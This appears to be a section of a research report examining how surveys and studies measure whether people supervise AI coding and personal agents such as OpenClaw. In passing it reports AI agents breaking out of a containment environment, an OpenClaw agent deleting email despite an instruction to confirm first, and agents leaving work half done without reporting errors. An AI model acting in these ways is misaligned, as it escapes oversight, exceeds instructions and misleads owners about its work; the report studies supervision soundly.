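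"Human in the loop" could mean approving each change, approving a plan, or checking a sample of the results each week. In a separate question about how respondents manage the behaviour of agents, 73% listed human approvals, 60% access controls and 48% planning steps. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them listed human approvals but had read-only or fully autonomous agents, since only 65% had a human in the loop. A read-only agent has little that needs approval, so some respondents with "full autonomy" probably do approve things at some stage, perhaps just before the finished work goes live. The companies caution that the number of people answering varied by question, so this is only a plausible reading.

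The technology news site VentureBeat asked about that last stage, the release of changes to live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisation let some production changes through on automated checks alone, or was preparing its systems to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July.

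Plumb presents the drop as growing hesitancy. A fall of 19 points in a month is very large for a practice that companies have to build into their systems. The question also combines current practice with plans, so companies could have postponed plans without withdrawing any permission already given. VentureBeat may also have reached different people in August. The 56% doesn't show how many organisations already let agents change live systems without human review, which is the number that matters for supervision.

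### Placing people on levels

Nikolas Burk's *State of Agentic Coders* (2026) instead sorts developers into types, placing each respondent on a numbered spectrum of ways to work with coding agents. Burk ran the survey from January through March 2026, received 199 valid responses, and reports no funding from or affiliation with any company. It is the smallest survey discussed here and the only one without a commercial sponsor.

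The largest group, at 31%, is Level 3, which Burk calls prompt engineers. They write prompts, review the resulting code and make targeted fixes. The level touches on supervision, but it combines review with prompting and editing, so a developer who writes careful prompts and skips the review doesn't clearly fit any level.

Burk takes the result as a sign that most developers aren't running many agents in coordinated workflows, whatever social media may suggest. The 31% alone isn't enough to show that, since the other 69% are on other levels. Stack Overflow's companion question is better evidence, with only 16% reporting overlapping or coordinated agents. People at higher levels also don't necessarily supervise less, though ranking the levels can give that impression. Someone who coordinates ten agents may have built stricter checks than someone who uses one, so asking people what they check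 is a better measure of supervision than their level.

### Run length, schedules and parallel agents

None of the figures above counts overnight or scheduled runs, or measures how long an agent works before a person looks at it. The closest Stack Overflow's poll comes to run length is the phrase "long periods" in its explanation of "Mostly", and respondents had to decide for themselves whether that meant twenty minutes or a whole night.

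Survey questions about hours of AI use measure the person's time, not how long an agent runs unattended. Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey found that 31% of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with AI tools. In 2025, DORA asked people how many hours they had interacted with AI on their most recent day at work. A developer who spends ten minutes setting up an agent that then works until morning would report ten minutes, while one who spends four hours approving an agent's every step would report four hours, even though the second agent is better supervised.

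The number of agents a person runs at once is a more useful clue. Someone running five in parallel can closely follow only one at a time, even if she intends to watch them all. However, Stack Overflow's companion question doesn't record how many agents people use, and several specialised agents might take turns. The post also describes the 68% with a single agent as preferring a predictable setup, but the question was about what they do now, and some might run more agents if their employer paid for them.

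Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) does give a count. Temporal sells software that keeps long, multi-step processes running reliably, including those that involve agents. It commissioned the survey company Qualtrics to recruit 650 agent users in the United States and in the UK and its surrounding region between 29 April and 25 May 2026. Temporal kept 554 responses after dropping those it considered low quality. The respondents include IT directors and chief executives as well as engineers.

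Temporal's respondents run a median of five agents. The mean is 10.7 because a few people report very large numbers, and 2.2% (about 12 people) run more than fifty. In the same weeks, Stack Overflow found that about two-thirds of agent users have a single-agent setup. The results probably differ as much because of what the surveys counted as because of whom they reached. Temporal defines an agent as one instance of a language model that can take several steps on its own, so a developer with five Claude Code windows open would have five agents. In Stack Overflow's poll, she could call this a single-agent setup because the windows don't coordinate. An IT director might count every agent in the department.

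Temporal's respondents also use agents more heavily. About 81% use them daily, compared with 63% of the agent users in Stack Overflow's poll. It is unclear whether the median respondent's five agents run at the same time. If they do, that person must leave most of the work unwatched at any given moment. If the figure covers every agent a person has set up, it is of little use for estimating how much agent work goes unwatched.

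Temporal also reports that 21.8% use agents "continuously". This seems to be the top of a frequency scale, since 9% also say that they run into issues "continuously". A respondent who uses an agent all day would choose it, even if she is at her desk the whole time, so the figure doesn't show how many agents run around the clock.

Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey had 103 questions, so it would have been the best place to ask about unattended runs. The AI results that Stack Overflow highlights cover which tools people use, for what tasks and for how many hours, along with their attitudes and their trust in the output. They don't cover unattended runs, run length or parallel agents. One of the less prominent questions may, and the full data set, which Stack Overflow has promised to release, would show whether it does.

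Stack Overflow's write-up still raises the idea of unsupervised teams of agents. The share of respondents who work for themselves rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, and Stack Overflow suggests that some are setting out alone "backed up by their own team of agents". That is a reasonable guess, but layoffs, which Stack Overflow also mentions, could produce the same rise. To link the rise to agents, the survey would have to ask respondents how many they use.

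### Which point of control each question touches

The table shows how each question relates to the three points at which a person can control an agent. "Partly" means that the answer depends on that point of control but also on something else.

| Question | Who ran or paid for it | Approving beforehand | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, April 2026: tasks without intervention | Stack Overflow | Partly, in "Never" and "Rarely" | Partly, in "Rarely", "Sometimes" and "Often" | No |
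| Stack Overflow, April 2026: one agent or several | Stack Overflow | No | Indirectly, because several agents are harder to watch | No |
| Notion, Amplify and Vercel: permissions | The three companies | Yes, though "human in the loop" is vague | No | Unclear |
| Notion, Amplify and Vercel: controls | The three companies | Yes, as "human approvals" | No | Unclear |
| VentureBeat: production changes on automated checks alone | VentureBeat | No | No | Yes, before release, but mixed with plans |
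| Burk: levels | Burk, without vendor funding | No | No | Partly, within Level 3 |
| Temporal: number of agents | Temporal, through Qualtrics | No | Indirectly, if the agents run at once | No |
| DORA, 2025: frequency of agent mode | Google | Partly, as "possibly" without oversight | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| JetBrains, 2026: share of code from agents | JetBrains | No | No | No |

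## Reading the answers on trust and review

Few of those questions cover what happens after an agent finishes its work. The surveys that cover that stage in most detail ask developers whether they trust AI output and whether they check it, and headlines tend to conflate the two answers.

Whether someone trusts an agent's work, whether they check it, and how thoroughly they check it are separate questions. The developer whose shop shows the wrong delivery date may trust the agent, thinking its fix is probably right, and may or may not look at the fix before it goes live. If she looks, she may read the four changed lines or only glance at the date on the screen. A programmer at a bank can trust an agent a good deal and still read every line because her employer requires it, while someone building a throwaway demo can distrust the code completely and never open it. Usage logs of approved prompts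 and rejected plans don't show whether anyone read the code.

### Sonar's figures on trust, checking and effort

In October 2025 Sonar asked 1,149 AI users about all three. They rated how far they agreed with a list of statements, including "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" and "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it".

| Answer | Trust that AI code is correct | Always check before committing |
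|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 25% | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 23% | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 31% | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 17% | 3% |

Sonar's headline findings are that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code and only 48% always check it. The 96% includes everyone who didn't answer "completely agree" to the statement that AI code is correct, even the quarter of developers who somewhat agreed. A careful programmer might not completely agree with that statement about a colleague's code or her own.

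Because "always" allows no exceptions, it is hard to tell what respondents meant by somewhat agreeing with the statement about checking. Some of the 27% who chose that answer probably check nearly every time, and others may check every time but quickly. Only 14% disagreed.

Sonar presents the two headlines as a gap between doubt and behaviour. If only the strongest answers count, the gap is certain, because at least 48% of respondents neither fully trust AI code nor fully agree that they always check it. If any agreement counts, the gap could disappear, because the 25% who don't agree that they always check could all be among the 29% who trust the code. Only a count of how many people gave each pair of answers would show which reading is closer to the truth.

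The words "before committing" also fit agents badly. A commit saves changes to a project's history. A coding agent can make commits itself, and many teams review code later, when someone asks to merge the changes into the main code base (a pull request). A developer who reads every line at that point could truthfully disagree with Sonar's statement. "AI-generated or assisted code" also covers one-line completions, which a developer sees as she accepts them. Sonar asked about agent use by "your team / company", and only 25% reported regular use, so the 48% describes checking AI code in general and is weak evidence about checking an agent's work.

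Sonar reports that 95% of developers spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and that 59% call that effort moderate or substantial. Of 1,138 people asked to compare reviewing AI code with reviewing code written by developers, 38% said AI code takes more effort and 27% said less.

These answers don't measure how thoroughly developers review AI code, because the 95% and the 59% combine looking for mistakes with fixing them. Someone who glanced at the code, released it and spent the next afternoon fixing what broke would report substantial effort, while a developer with excellent automatic tests might report very little. Experience also complicates the comparison. Among developers with ten years' experience or less, 40% said that AI code takes more effort to review, compared with 29% of those with twenty years or more. Sonar suggests that more experienced developers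 choose their uses of AI more carefully or are more confident of catching errors, but the figures are equally consistent with them reading the code less closely.

Sonar's report ends with a chapter promoting the company's code-checking product, SonarQube, as the "essential verification layer for AI code". According to that chapter, developers who don't use SonarQube are 80% more likely to report more frequent outages because of AI. This compares 7% of non-users with 4% of users, and companies that pay for code checks may be more careful in other ways too. Some respondents also came from the company's own user forum, according to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, and people there probably think about code quality more than most. The commercial interest shows more in the emphasis than in the numbers, since a company with nothing to sell might have led with the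 three-quarters who agree that they always check.

### From 33% to 87% in a year

Reported trust in AI nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026 in Stack Overflow's annual survey, mostly because the question changed.

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. Of 33,244 respondents, 33% trusted it (3.1% highly, 29.6% somewhat) and 46% distrusted it (19.6% highly, 26.1% somewhat). The remaining 22% or so neither trusted nor distrusted it.

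In 2026 Stack Overflow asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents". It replaced the scale with six statements and had respondents choose one.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
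| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

The four answers that begin with "I trust it" add up to 87%. The results site says that 87% had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

A developer who finds that her agent is wrong about one time in five, and therefore reads everything it writes, would probably have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusts its accuracy. In 2026 she would naturally answer that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. Her opinion and habits are the same, but she has moved from the 46% to the 87%. The new list also has no middle answer for people who neither trust nor distrust AI, so most of them would have chosen some form of trust.

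The people who answered probably changed as well. In 2025, almost as many people answered the trust question as the one on using AI tools, to which 21.5% had said no, so many non-users must have rated AI's accuracy. In 2026, according to Ardan Labs, 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool. If the other 17% had answered the trust question in proportion, they would number about 2,400. Only 74 people chose the answer for non-users, and adding everyone who doesn't trust AI for most work tasks brings the total to just 1,828. Most non-users probably never saw the question or skipped it. If no non-user trusted AI in 2025, the 33% who did would be about 42% of AI users, so leaving non-users out could add up to nine points without anyone changing their mind.

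The 2025 DORA survey shows how much the answer options can affect the level of trust a survey finds. Its trust question offers "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal". Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 4% of respondents trusted AI a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all. By Stack Overflow's 2026 method of counting, as many as 93% had some trust in AI, while Stack Overflow's own scale gave 33% in 2025.

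| Survey | What people rated | Strongest trust | Total counted as trusting | Strongest distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Accuracy of AI output | 3% | 33% | 20% |
| DORA, 2025 | Trust in AI | 4% | 24% | 7% |
| Sonar, October 2025 | Whether AI code is functionally correct | 4% | 29% | 17% |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Output of AI tools or agents | 7% | 87% | 12% |

Only 3% to 7% of respondents trust AI without reservation, however the question is worded, and this is the most dependable finding on trust in any of these surveys. The totals depend on which answers each organisation counted as trust.

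The 2026 site gives 31% as the trust figure for "last year", but the 2025 result was 33%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, which matches no group on the results page. The 31% may come from developers with ten or more years of experience, the one group with that result. More likely, it comes from the announcement of the 2025 results, which has nearly identical phrasing. There, Stack Overflow (2025) said that 46% of developers didn't trust AI's accuracy, "a significant increase from 31% last year". That 31% was the share who *distrusted* AI in 2024, so if somebody carried it over, the site compares trust in 2026 with distrust two years earlier. Only Stack Overflow could confirm this.

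Trust levels in 2024 and 2025 are hard to compare. Stack Overflow put trust at 40% in 2024 and later wrote that a neutral option introduced in 2025 "redistributed responses". But if 40% trusted AI in 2024 and 31% distrusted it, the remaining 29% must have given some other answer, so 2025 can't have been the first year respondents could take neither side.

Answers to Stack Overflow's question about attitudes changed much less. Both years, the survey asked how favourably people view using AI tools, with six answer options that differ only slightly in wording. The favourable share went from 59.7% to 62.0%, and the unfavourable share from 20.4% to 21.5%. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 pulse survey, 47% strongly agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of agents, down from 57% in 2025, although the pulse survey covered a much smaller and different group. Trust probably rose somewhat,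 but by far less than 54 points.

The most popular answer of 2026, trusting output "when I can easily verify" it, is also weaker evidence of supervision than it seems, because people who can easily verify output may not verify much of it. The site's summary adds to the confusion by reporting that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", when low risk was part of a separate answer that 16% chose.

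### Watching developers work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*, avoided some of these problems by observing people at work. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software without reading the code. The researchers, most of them at the University of California San Diego, recruited 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched each developer work for 45 minutes over a video call. The developers used their own tools, chose their own tasks and talked through what they were doing. The researchers then interviewed each of them for half an hour.

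Nine of the 13 participants let agents write large parts of the code and, according to Huang and colleagues, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, all working outside their usual field, specified what they wanted and watched how the program behaved, without necessarily reading the code. The last participant used an agent only to explain an unfamiliar code base, and was annoyed when it once changed a file he was working on.

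Participants kept control mainly by giving the agent only a few steps at a time. On average, they had it carry out 2.1 steps per prompt before looking at the result. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at a time. Others rejected software packages the agent proposed installing, saved versions they could return to, or followed the agent's reasoning on screen while it worked.

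Even here, "reviewed every change" covers a range of habits. Huang and colleagues summarise how each of the nine participants verified the agent's work. They list one as reviewing code for structure and syntax, and another as reading pull requests. A third compared a plan with the requirements line by line. One tried the changes in the program's interface, and another relied on test runs and a linter, a program that flags suspect code. Some of the nine surely did several of these.

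The survey half of the study had 99 usable answers from experienced developers, who weren't directly asked whether they reviewed the code. Half of them (50) mentioned setting the requirements and design themselves. The question closest to review was how often they felt they had to modify the agent's code on their latest task. Thirty-seven said about half the time, 30 said usually or always, and 32 said seldom or never. Developers who often changed the code must have looked at it, but those who rarely changed it may have done so either because the code was good or because they didn't look.

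Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers "validate all agentic outputs", which is a stronger claim than their data support. Nine out of 13 is 69%, and even if the 13 had been a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere from about 39% to 91%. Most of the 13 came through social media and personal contacts. They also knew that a researcher was recording them, which can make people more careful than usual. The sessions lasted 45 minutes, too short for an overnight run, so the study could hardly have caught someone leaving an agent alone.

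The survey respondents were also a narrow group. The researchers emailed 4,141 people who had been active in public projects, many of them related to AI, and about 6% replied. The researchers looked for people who were having some success with agents because they wanted to learn which strategies work. The study is good evidence of how attentive developers supervise agents, but it doesn't show how common such developers are.

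### What "I review it" can mean

Some survey results that seem to show how people review code measure something else. In its write-up of the April 2026 poll, Stack Overflow said human review "remains the gold standard", but the figures it gave were about autopilot and single-agent setups. The 2026 results site introduces the topic of how AI users verify answers, then reports that 93% want AI to cite its sources. That figure measures what users want from the tool, and it includes the 14% who find citations only somewhat important.

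A 2025 Stack Overflow question came closer to measuring review. It asked whether vibe coding was part of respondents' professional work, and 77% said no. Huang and colleagues note that the original description of vibe coding had people who "don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes). But Stack Overflow defined it only as generating software from prompts, so a developer who prompts an agent all day and reads every line could answer yes.

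Other figures cover checking by machines. Of 799 people whom Sonar asked about static analysis, which examines code without running it, 57% said their company or team applied it to AI-generated code. Sonar also found that 55% of respondents worked in a team or company that uses AI tools for code review, and 47% of those called the tools very or extremely effective. Stack Overflow's 2025 results suggest a much lower figure. Its counts for each answer add up to about 20% of developers using AI, mostly or partly, for "committing and reviewing code". Sonar left out people who don't use AI. It also asked about whole teams, so a developer whose colleague once tried an AI reviewer could say yes to Sonar and no to Stack Overflow.

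The table lists the main things a developer may mean by reviewing an agent's code, with the available evidence on how common each is.

| Way of reviewing | What can slip through | Evidence of how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every changed line | Effects on code elsewhere that the reader didn't open | No clear figure, because the nine developers in Huang and colleagues' study also reviewed in other ways |
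| Skimming the changes | Code that looks correct but isn't | No figure |
| Trying the program | Cases that nobody tries, such as a Sunday order | The main method of three of Huang and colleagues' 13 |
| Running tests | Whatever the tests leave out or get wrong | No figure for developers overall |
| Static analysis | Well-formed code that does the wrong thing | 57% of teams, according to Sonar |
| Asking another AI model | Mistakes that both models make | 55% of teams use AI in code review, according to Sonar |

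Skimming is the weakest of these methods against the fault that developers most often see in AI code. Sonar found that 61% of developers agree that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". Tests can also miss faults when the agent writes both the code and the tests. If it has misunderstood how the shop counts Sundays, its test will expect the wrong date and pass.

The amount of code matters as much as the method. Suppose the shop's owner has the agent rebuild her whole checkout, and it returns 6,000 lines. Reading them carefully at 300 lines an hour (an invented but plausible speed) would take her twenty hours, probably far longer than the agent took. She is more likely to read the part that takes payments, skim the rest, run the tests and place a few trial orders. All of that counts as reviewing, so she could honestly say in a survey that she always checks the agent's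 code, although nobody has read most of it closely.

In October 2025, 47% of Sonar's respondents with ten years' experience or less already agreed that AI was generating too many lines of code, compared with 32% of those with twenty years or more. In the same survey, 36% said AI had made their code quality reviews more rigorous, and 12% said their reviews had become less rigorous and less hands-on.

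The developers in Huang and colleagues' study could check as much as they did because they asked for about two steps at a time. A developer who lets an agent work through all 70 steps of a plan before looking has much more to check at the end. Both kinds of developer would fall in the same 48% in Sonar's survey if they completely agreed that they always check their code.

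## Finding evidence on hobbyists who run personal agents

Nearly all the figures so far describe people at work, most of them writing code. Someone who runs an agent at home to sort her mail and plan her holidays is counted only if she is also a developer and thinks of the agent as something she uses for her job.

### Why the large surveys miss them

Stack Overflow, JetBrains and Sonar all limited their questions or their samples to work, which excludes most hobbyists. Stack Overflow also recruits mostly from visitors to its own site, and Sonar recruited partly through its user forum, so hobbyists who don't use those sites are unlikely to see either survey.

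The only figures on a personal agent from a survey of this kind are in the April 2026 pulse survey. According to Stack Overflow's article, 17% had used OpenClaw and 32% wanted to, but the description of its chart gives 19% and 45%. A different denominator can't explain the mismatch, because it would change every tool's figure by the same proportion, and the chart puts use of OpenAI's agent toolkit at 27%, almost twice the article's 14%. The article's 17% is the more cautious figure to quote for OpenClaw use.

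It is unclear whether the 17% covers all 1,100 respondents, which would make it about 190 people, or only those who use agents at work, which would make it about 110. Someone who tried OpenClaw for one afternoon counts as having used it. The question was also about tools used "for work", so a developer who runs OpenClaw only at home should not have ticked the box, though some probably did. Hermes Agent, another framework on the list, reached 6%, a number that appears only in the chart.

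### What a personal agent does all day

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that some people run on a dedicated computer. In February, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, collected press reports of people buying tiny Raspberry Pi computers for this purpose. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs continuously and connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and other chat apps, so the owner gives it instructions by texting it. It can read files, browse the web and send messages, and it remembers earlier conversations. It also acts when nobody has texted it. The United Nations University (UNU, 2026) describes a program that runs on a schedule while its owner sleeps.

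A survey that only asks whether people approve each action would put owners who restrict their personal agents in the same group as owners who don't. The question makes sense for a coding agent, because the developer has usually just typed a request and is still at the keyboard when the permission prompt appears. But a personal agent may start work on a timer at three in the morning. If it needs approval then, it waits until breakfast, which defeats much of the purpose of having it. Most owners who get any use out of it overnight must therefore answer no, however careful they are. One may have put the agent on a separate computer with no access to her bank and set it up so that it can draft emails but never send them, while another may have connected it to all his accounts and devices.

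Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, offer better terms for supervision, based on what OpenClaw users write on Reddit. They distinguish a gate, which is a limit the owner sets once that holds without anyone watching; a record, which the owner can check afterwards; and a request, which somebody has to answer while the agent works. Survey questions about approval mostly measure requests. The Reddit users had few complaints about gates and records. One kept a single standing rule on what the agent sent out, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the run alone. Requests annoyed people, especially when they came twice or in the wrong place. One owner couldn't get a Mac mini to stop asking permission for things they had already told it to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared,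 and had to keep a browser open elsewhere to authorise each step.

### A questionnaire for OpenClaw users

The largest questionnaire study of OpenClaw users came out in March 2026. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework*, Du (2026) studied what makes people plan to keep using the program. Du recruited respondents through the online survey platform Credamo and online communities for AI tools, screened out anyone who had never used OpenClaw, and collected 436 valid responses. Of the respondents, 42% were students, 21% were academics or researchers, and 37% worked in industry. More than half were under 30, and 59% had a postgraduate degree.

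Respondents rated 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The three on intention, such as "I intend to continue using OpenClaw in the future", averaged 3.90, and the three on distrust averaged 2.94, close to the midpoint. In a statistical model Du fitted to the answers, an opinion of OpenClaw one standard deviation better went with an intention to continue using it 0.49 standard deviations stronger. The same increase in distrust went with an intention 0.22 standard deviations weaker. A good opinion was most closely associated with the belief that OpenClaw is better than the alternatives, and distrust with a sense of risk.

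None of the 27 statements is about supervision. The closest are about distrust, such as "I feel uneasy about depending on OpenClaw to perform tasks". In Du's model, distrust can only make people less keen to use the program, but an uneasy owner might keep the agent and check it every evening. That owner's answers would look the same as those of an uneasy owner who never checks. A high score for intention is even less informative, since someone who reads every log and someone who has never opened one may both plan to keep using the program.

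The sample limits the study too. Du didn't ask whether people ran OpenClaw for themselves or for a job, or on whose computer, so the hobbyists can't be identified. The program had existed for only about four months when the study appeared, so few respondents can have settled into a routine. Anyone who had "previously used" it could take part, including people who had stopped.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes closer to observing people as they use OpenClaw, but not at home. In the study, 20 students new to agents tried it on a study computer with a test email account and folders of invented tuition bills and internship offers. Before and after, they answered questionnaires about their trust in the agent and the safeguards they would want. They had the agent only for the session, so none of them had to decide whether to leave it running overnight.

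### Polls in online communities

Polls by enthusiast sites and forums reach some of the people the professional surveys miss. The best known on this subject comes from Android Authority, a site for phone enthusiasts, which asked readers of its OpenClaw coverage whether they would give a large language model full access to their computers. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) reported the result in September, though most of the votes dated from February.

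| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| No, for security reasons | 43% |
| Not interested in general | 27% |
| Yes, if properly secured | About 25% |
| Yes, without worries | Under 4% |

Horne doesn't report the number of votes. The poll measures what readers of a news site would be willing to do, and most of them presumably had no agent. "Properly secured" could mean a separate computer to one voter and a good password to another. Horne also notes that most people voted before an incident in which AI agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them, so some of that quarter may now be harder to satisfy.

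Slashdot, a long-running technology news site, ran a much bigger poll on a narrower subject. *How much of your coding is done by AI coding agents* (2026) went up on 21 June and drew 20,666 votes. The voters chose to take part, so the large number of votes doesn't make the poll representative. Like JetBrains' question, it measures delegation, and it covers only coding. Its 33 comments contain more about supervision. One commenter reviews the AI's changes before committing them, and another gave a comment the heading "I need to know what every line does". These two examples can't show how common such habits are.

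Users of coding agents have asked one another about supervision more directly on the forum of Product Hunt, a site where people launch new software. Ghani, in *The YOLO mode problem. How do you handle AI agent permissions?*, counted around 100 permission prompts an hour from Claude Code and Codex, and asked whether others approved them all by hand, skipped permissions altogether (the "YOLO mode" of the title) or wrote scripts to handle them. Ghani complained that no agent had rules for individual tools, but Claude Code now has allow, ask and deny rules that do this. fmerian, in *How do you like to work with AI coding agents?*, offered two types, "Human in the loop" for people who approve individual edits and "Agent first" for those who review the finished output and may run several sessions in parallel. Many people do both, depending on the task. Replies to these threads are useful for drafting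 a questionnaire because they show what habits exist and what words people use for them.

The most pointed questions come from the screening questionnaire for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), an academic study in which 16 people tried a new permission system. The questionnaire asked volunteers how they handle permission prompts, with options such as usually clicking "Allow" quickly, and how often they choose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop. This wording makes it easy to admit to carelessness, but the researchers used the questions to choose participants, so the answers don't show how common any habit is. The questions also have the same weakness as other approval questions when applied to an agent that works at night.

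A self-selected vote can show that a practice exists and, if the count is published, the minimum number of people who claim to follow it. It can't show what share of owners do, because the voters are people who read threads about agents, and they may not be typical of owners.

Hobbyists are not especially hard to reach, though. Self-hosters run their own software at home, such as photo storage or a media library, in place of a company's online service, which makes them likely owners of personal agents. Sholly's *2025 Self-Host User Survey Results* (2025) used a newsletter and one sponsor to collect 4,081 completed responses, nearly four times as many as Stack Overflow's pulse survey. The Self-Hosted Community Survey's *Survey Results 2025* (2025) had more than 850 respondents, 31% of whom self-host mainly for fun or as a hobby. Both surveys date from 2025, when OpenClaw was either unreleased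 or a few weeks old. Regular software updates were the most common security practice in the smaller survey, but only 60% of respondents reported them. This is a hint about supervision, since enthusiasts who don't regularly update the servers they already have may neglect an agent as well.

### What OpenClaw users write about

Ma and colleagues drew on far more material than any of these polls. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then picked out first-hand accounts, leaving 73,093 posts, and labelled each with the part of the agent it concerned, what the writer cared about, and whether the writer was getting it.

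Supervision is a minor subject in these posts. Based on the proportions that Ma and colleagues report, about 2.7% of the posts were mainly about approvals and other points where the user can step in, and about 3% were mainly about logs and seeing what the agent had done. What the agent consumed and cost accounted for 13%. Each post got only one label, so these counts leave out passing mentions of approval. More seriously, we can't tell from a lack of posts whether owners check on their agents, because neither an owner who checks the log every morning without trouble nor one who has never checked it has a reason to write about it.

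People who described the work of supervising were mostly unhappy with it. The researchers marked whether each post showed the writer getting what they cared about. It did in 68% of the posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 29% of the 1,914 posts about the effort of watching, checking and managing it. Ma and colleagues conclude that delegating takes this effort whichever controls the owner picks. The gap is large enough to remain even with a fair amount of labelling error. It may still exaggerate how burdened owners feel, since people are quicker to post about a nuisance than about a routine that works.

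None of these numbers is a rate among owners, because one person may have written a hundred of the posts. The researchers also tested the model's labels on the same 400 posts they had used to develop their categories, and their coders saw the model's answers while judging them, so the model's error rate on the other posts is unknown.

### Questions that nobody has put to owners

Four questions would tell us more about how people supervise personal agents than any item above, but none of these surveys and polls includes them. A small poll elsewhere may include them, for instance in the communities around Hermes Agent, locally run models or home automation.

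| Question for the owner | Closest existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last look at the agent's log? | Interviews with software professionals about how transparent agents are | Whether people read the logs they have |
| Did the agent keep running while you were away? | Stack Overflow's answer option about leaving an agent alone for "long periods" | Where the person was, and anything outside work |
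| Would anyone notice if it misbehaved, and how soon? | Du's statements on distrust and uncertainty | How the owner would find out |
| Did you switch off the agents you no longer use? | Reddit posts about staying with OpenClaw or leaving it | Whether the old agent is still running |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, includes interviews on transparency. Of the 13 interviewees who gave a view, four considered agents transparent, three partly so, and six didn't. One wanted every command logged for an audit trail, and in the accompanying survey 56% wanted finer control over what agents may do. People who want a log may never open it once they have one.

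Hobbyists may also read an agent's summary of its work instead of the log, because the summary is more pleasant. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) describes leaving OpenClaw to work overnight on a small computer and waking to a message that listed what it had done, where it was stuck and what it needed. Someone who reads such a message every morning could truthfully claim to review the agent's work every day. But the agent writes the summary, so if it has misunderstood a task, the summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding. A few of the Reddit users had this problem with cheap models that left work half done without reporting any error.

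It is hard to tell from owners' enthusiasm whether they would notice trouble. Fortune (2026) quoted the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent works through the night organising files, drafting plans and booking travel. He "felt withdrawal" when the computer it ran on went offline for six hours. He would clearly notice if the agent stopped, but it would be much harder to notice that it had sent one wrong file among hundreds of correct actions. Owners who notice a problem may still be unable to stop it. Willison quoted one whose OpenClaw started deleting email despite an instruction to confirm before acting, and who couldn't stop it from a phone.

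Evidence is scarcest for abandoned agents. An owner who loses interest can stop sending messages, and the program will keep running with whatever access it had. About 5,000 of the Reddit posts dealt with continuing to use OpenClaw or moving away from it, but a post about switching to a rival product doesn't show whether the writer removed OpenClaw. After repeated failures, some users moved OpenClaw to a different host, and each move can leave a forgotten copy behind.

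Cost is most likely to remind owners that their agent is running. One Reddit user discovered from the bill that OpenClaw was waking up 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled. An owner who pays a flat subscription would not get this warning, and neither would one whose agent uses a model on the same computer and costs only electricity.

Counting machines avoids relying on owners' memories, and a count exists for a related problem. UNU reports that in early 2026, 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were exposed to the internet, where strangers could try to reach them. That figure reflects how people had set the program up, and according to one Reddit user, its default settings left it exposed. The count can't separate copies in daily use from those their owners have forgotten. Only the owners could do that, and people who have forgotten an agent are unlikely to answer a survey about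 it.

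## Checking who answered the survey

A survey includes only people who see it and decide to take it, and their habits may differ from everyone else's. People who have forgotten about an agent are an extreme case of this problem.

To draw a random sample, an organiser picks names by chance from a list of the whole population, so everyone's chance of selection is known. In an opt-in sample, those chances are unknown and may be zero for some people, according to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024). Developers are hard to sample at random because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) describe an earlier study based on interviews with nine experts on such research, none of whom believed researchers who claimed to have drawn a random sample of developers.

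Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Stack Overflow acknowledged this in its notes on the 2024 survey. Developers who stopped visiting the site years ago probably won't hear about the survey. People in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria can't take part because the survey platform blocks those countries.

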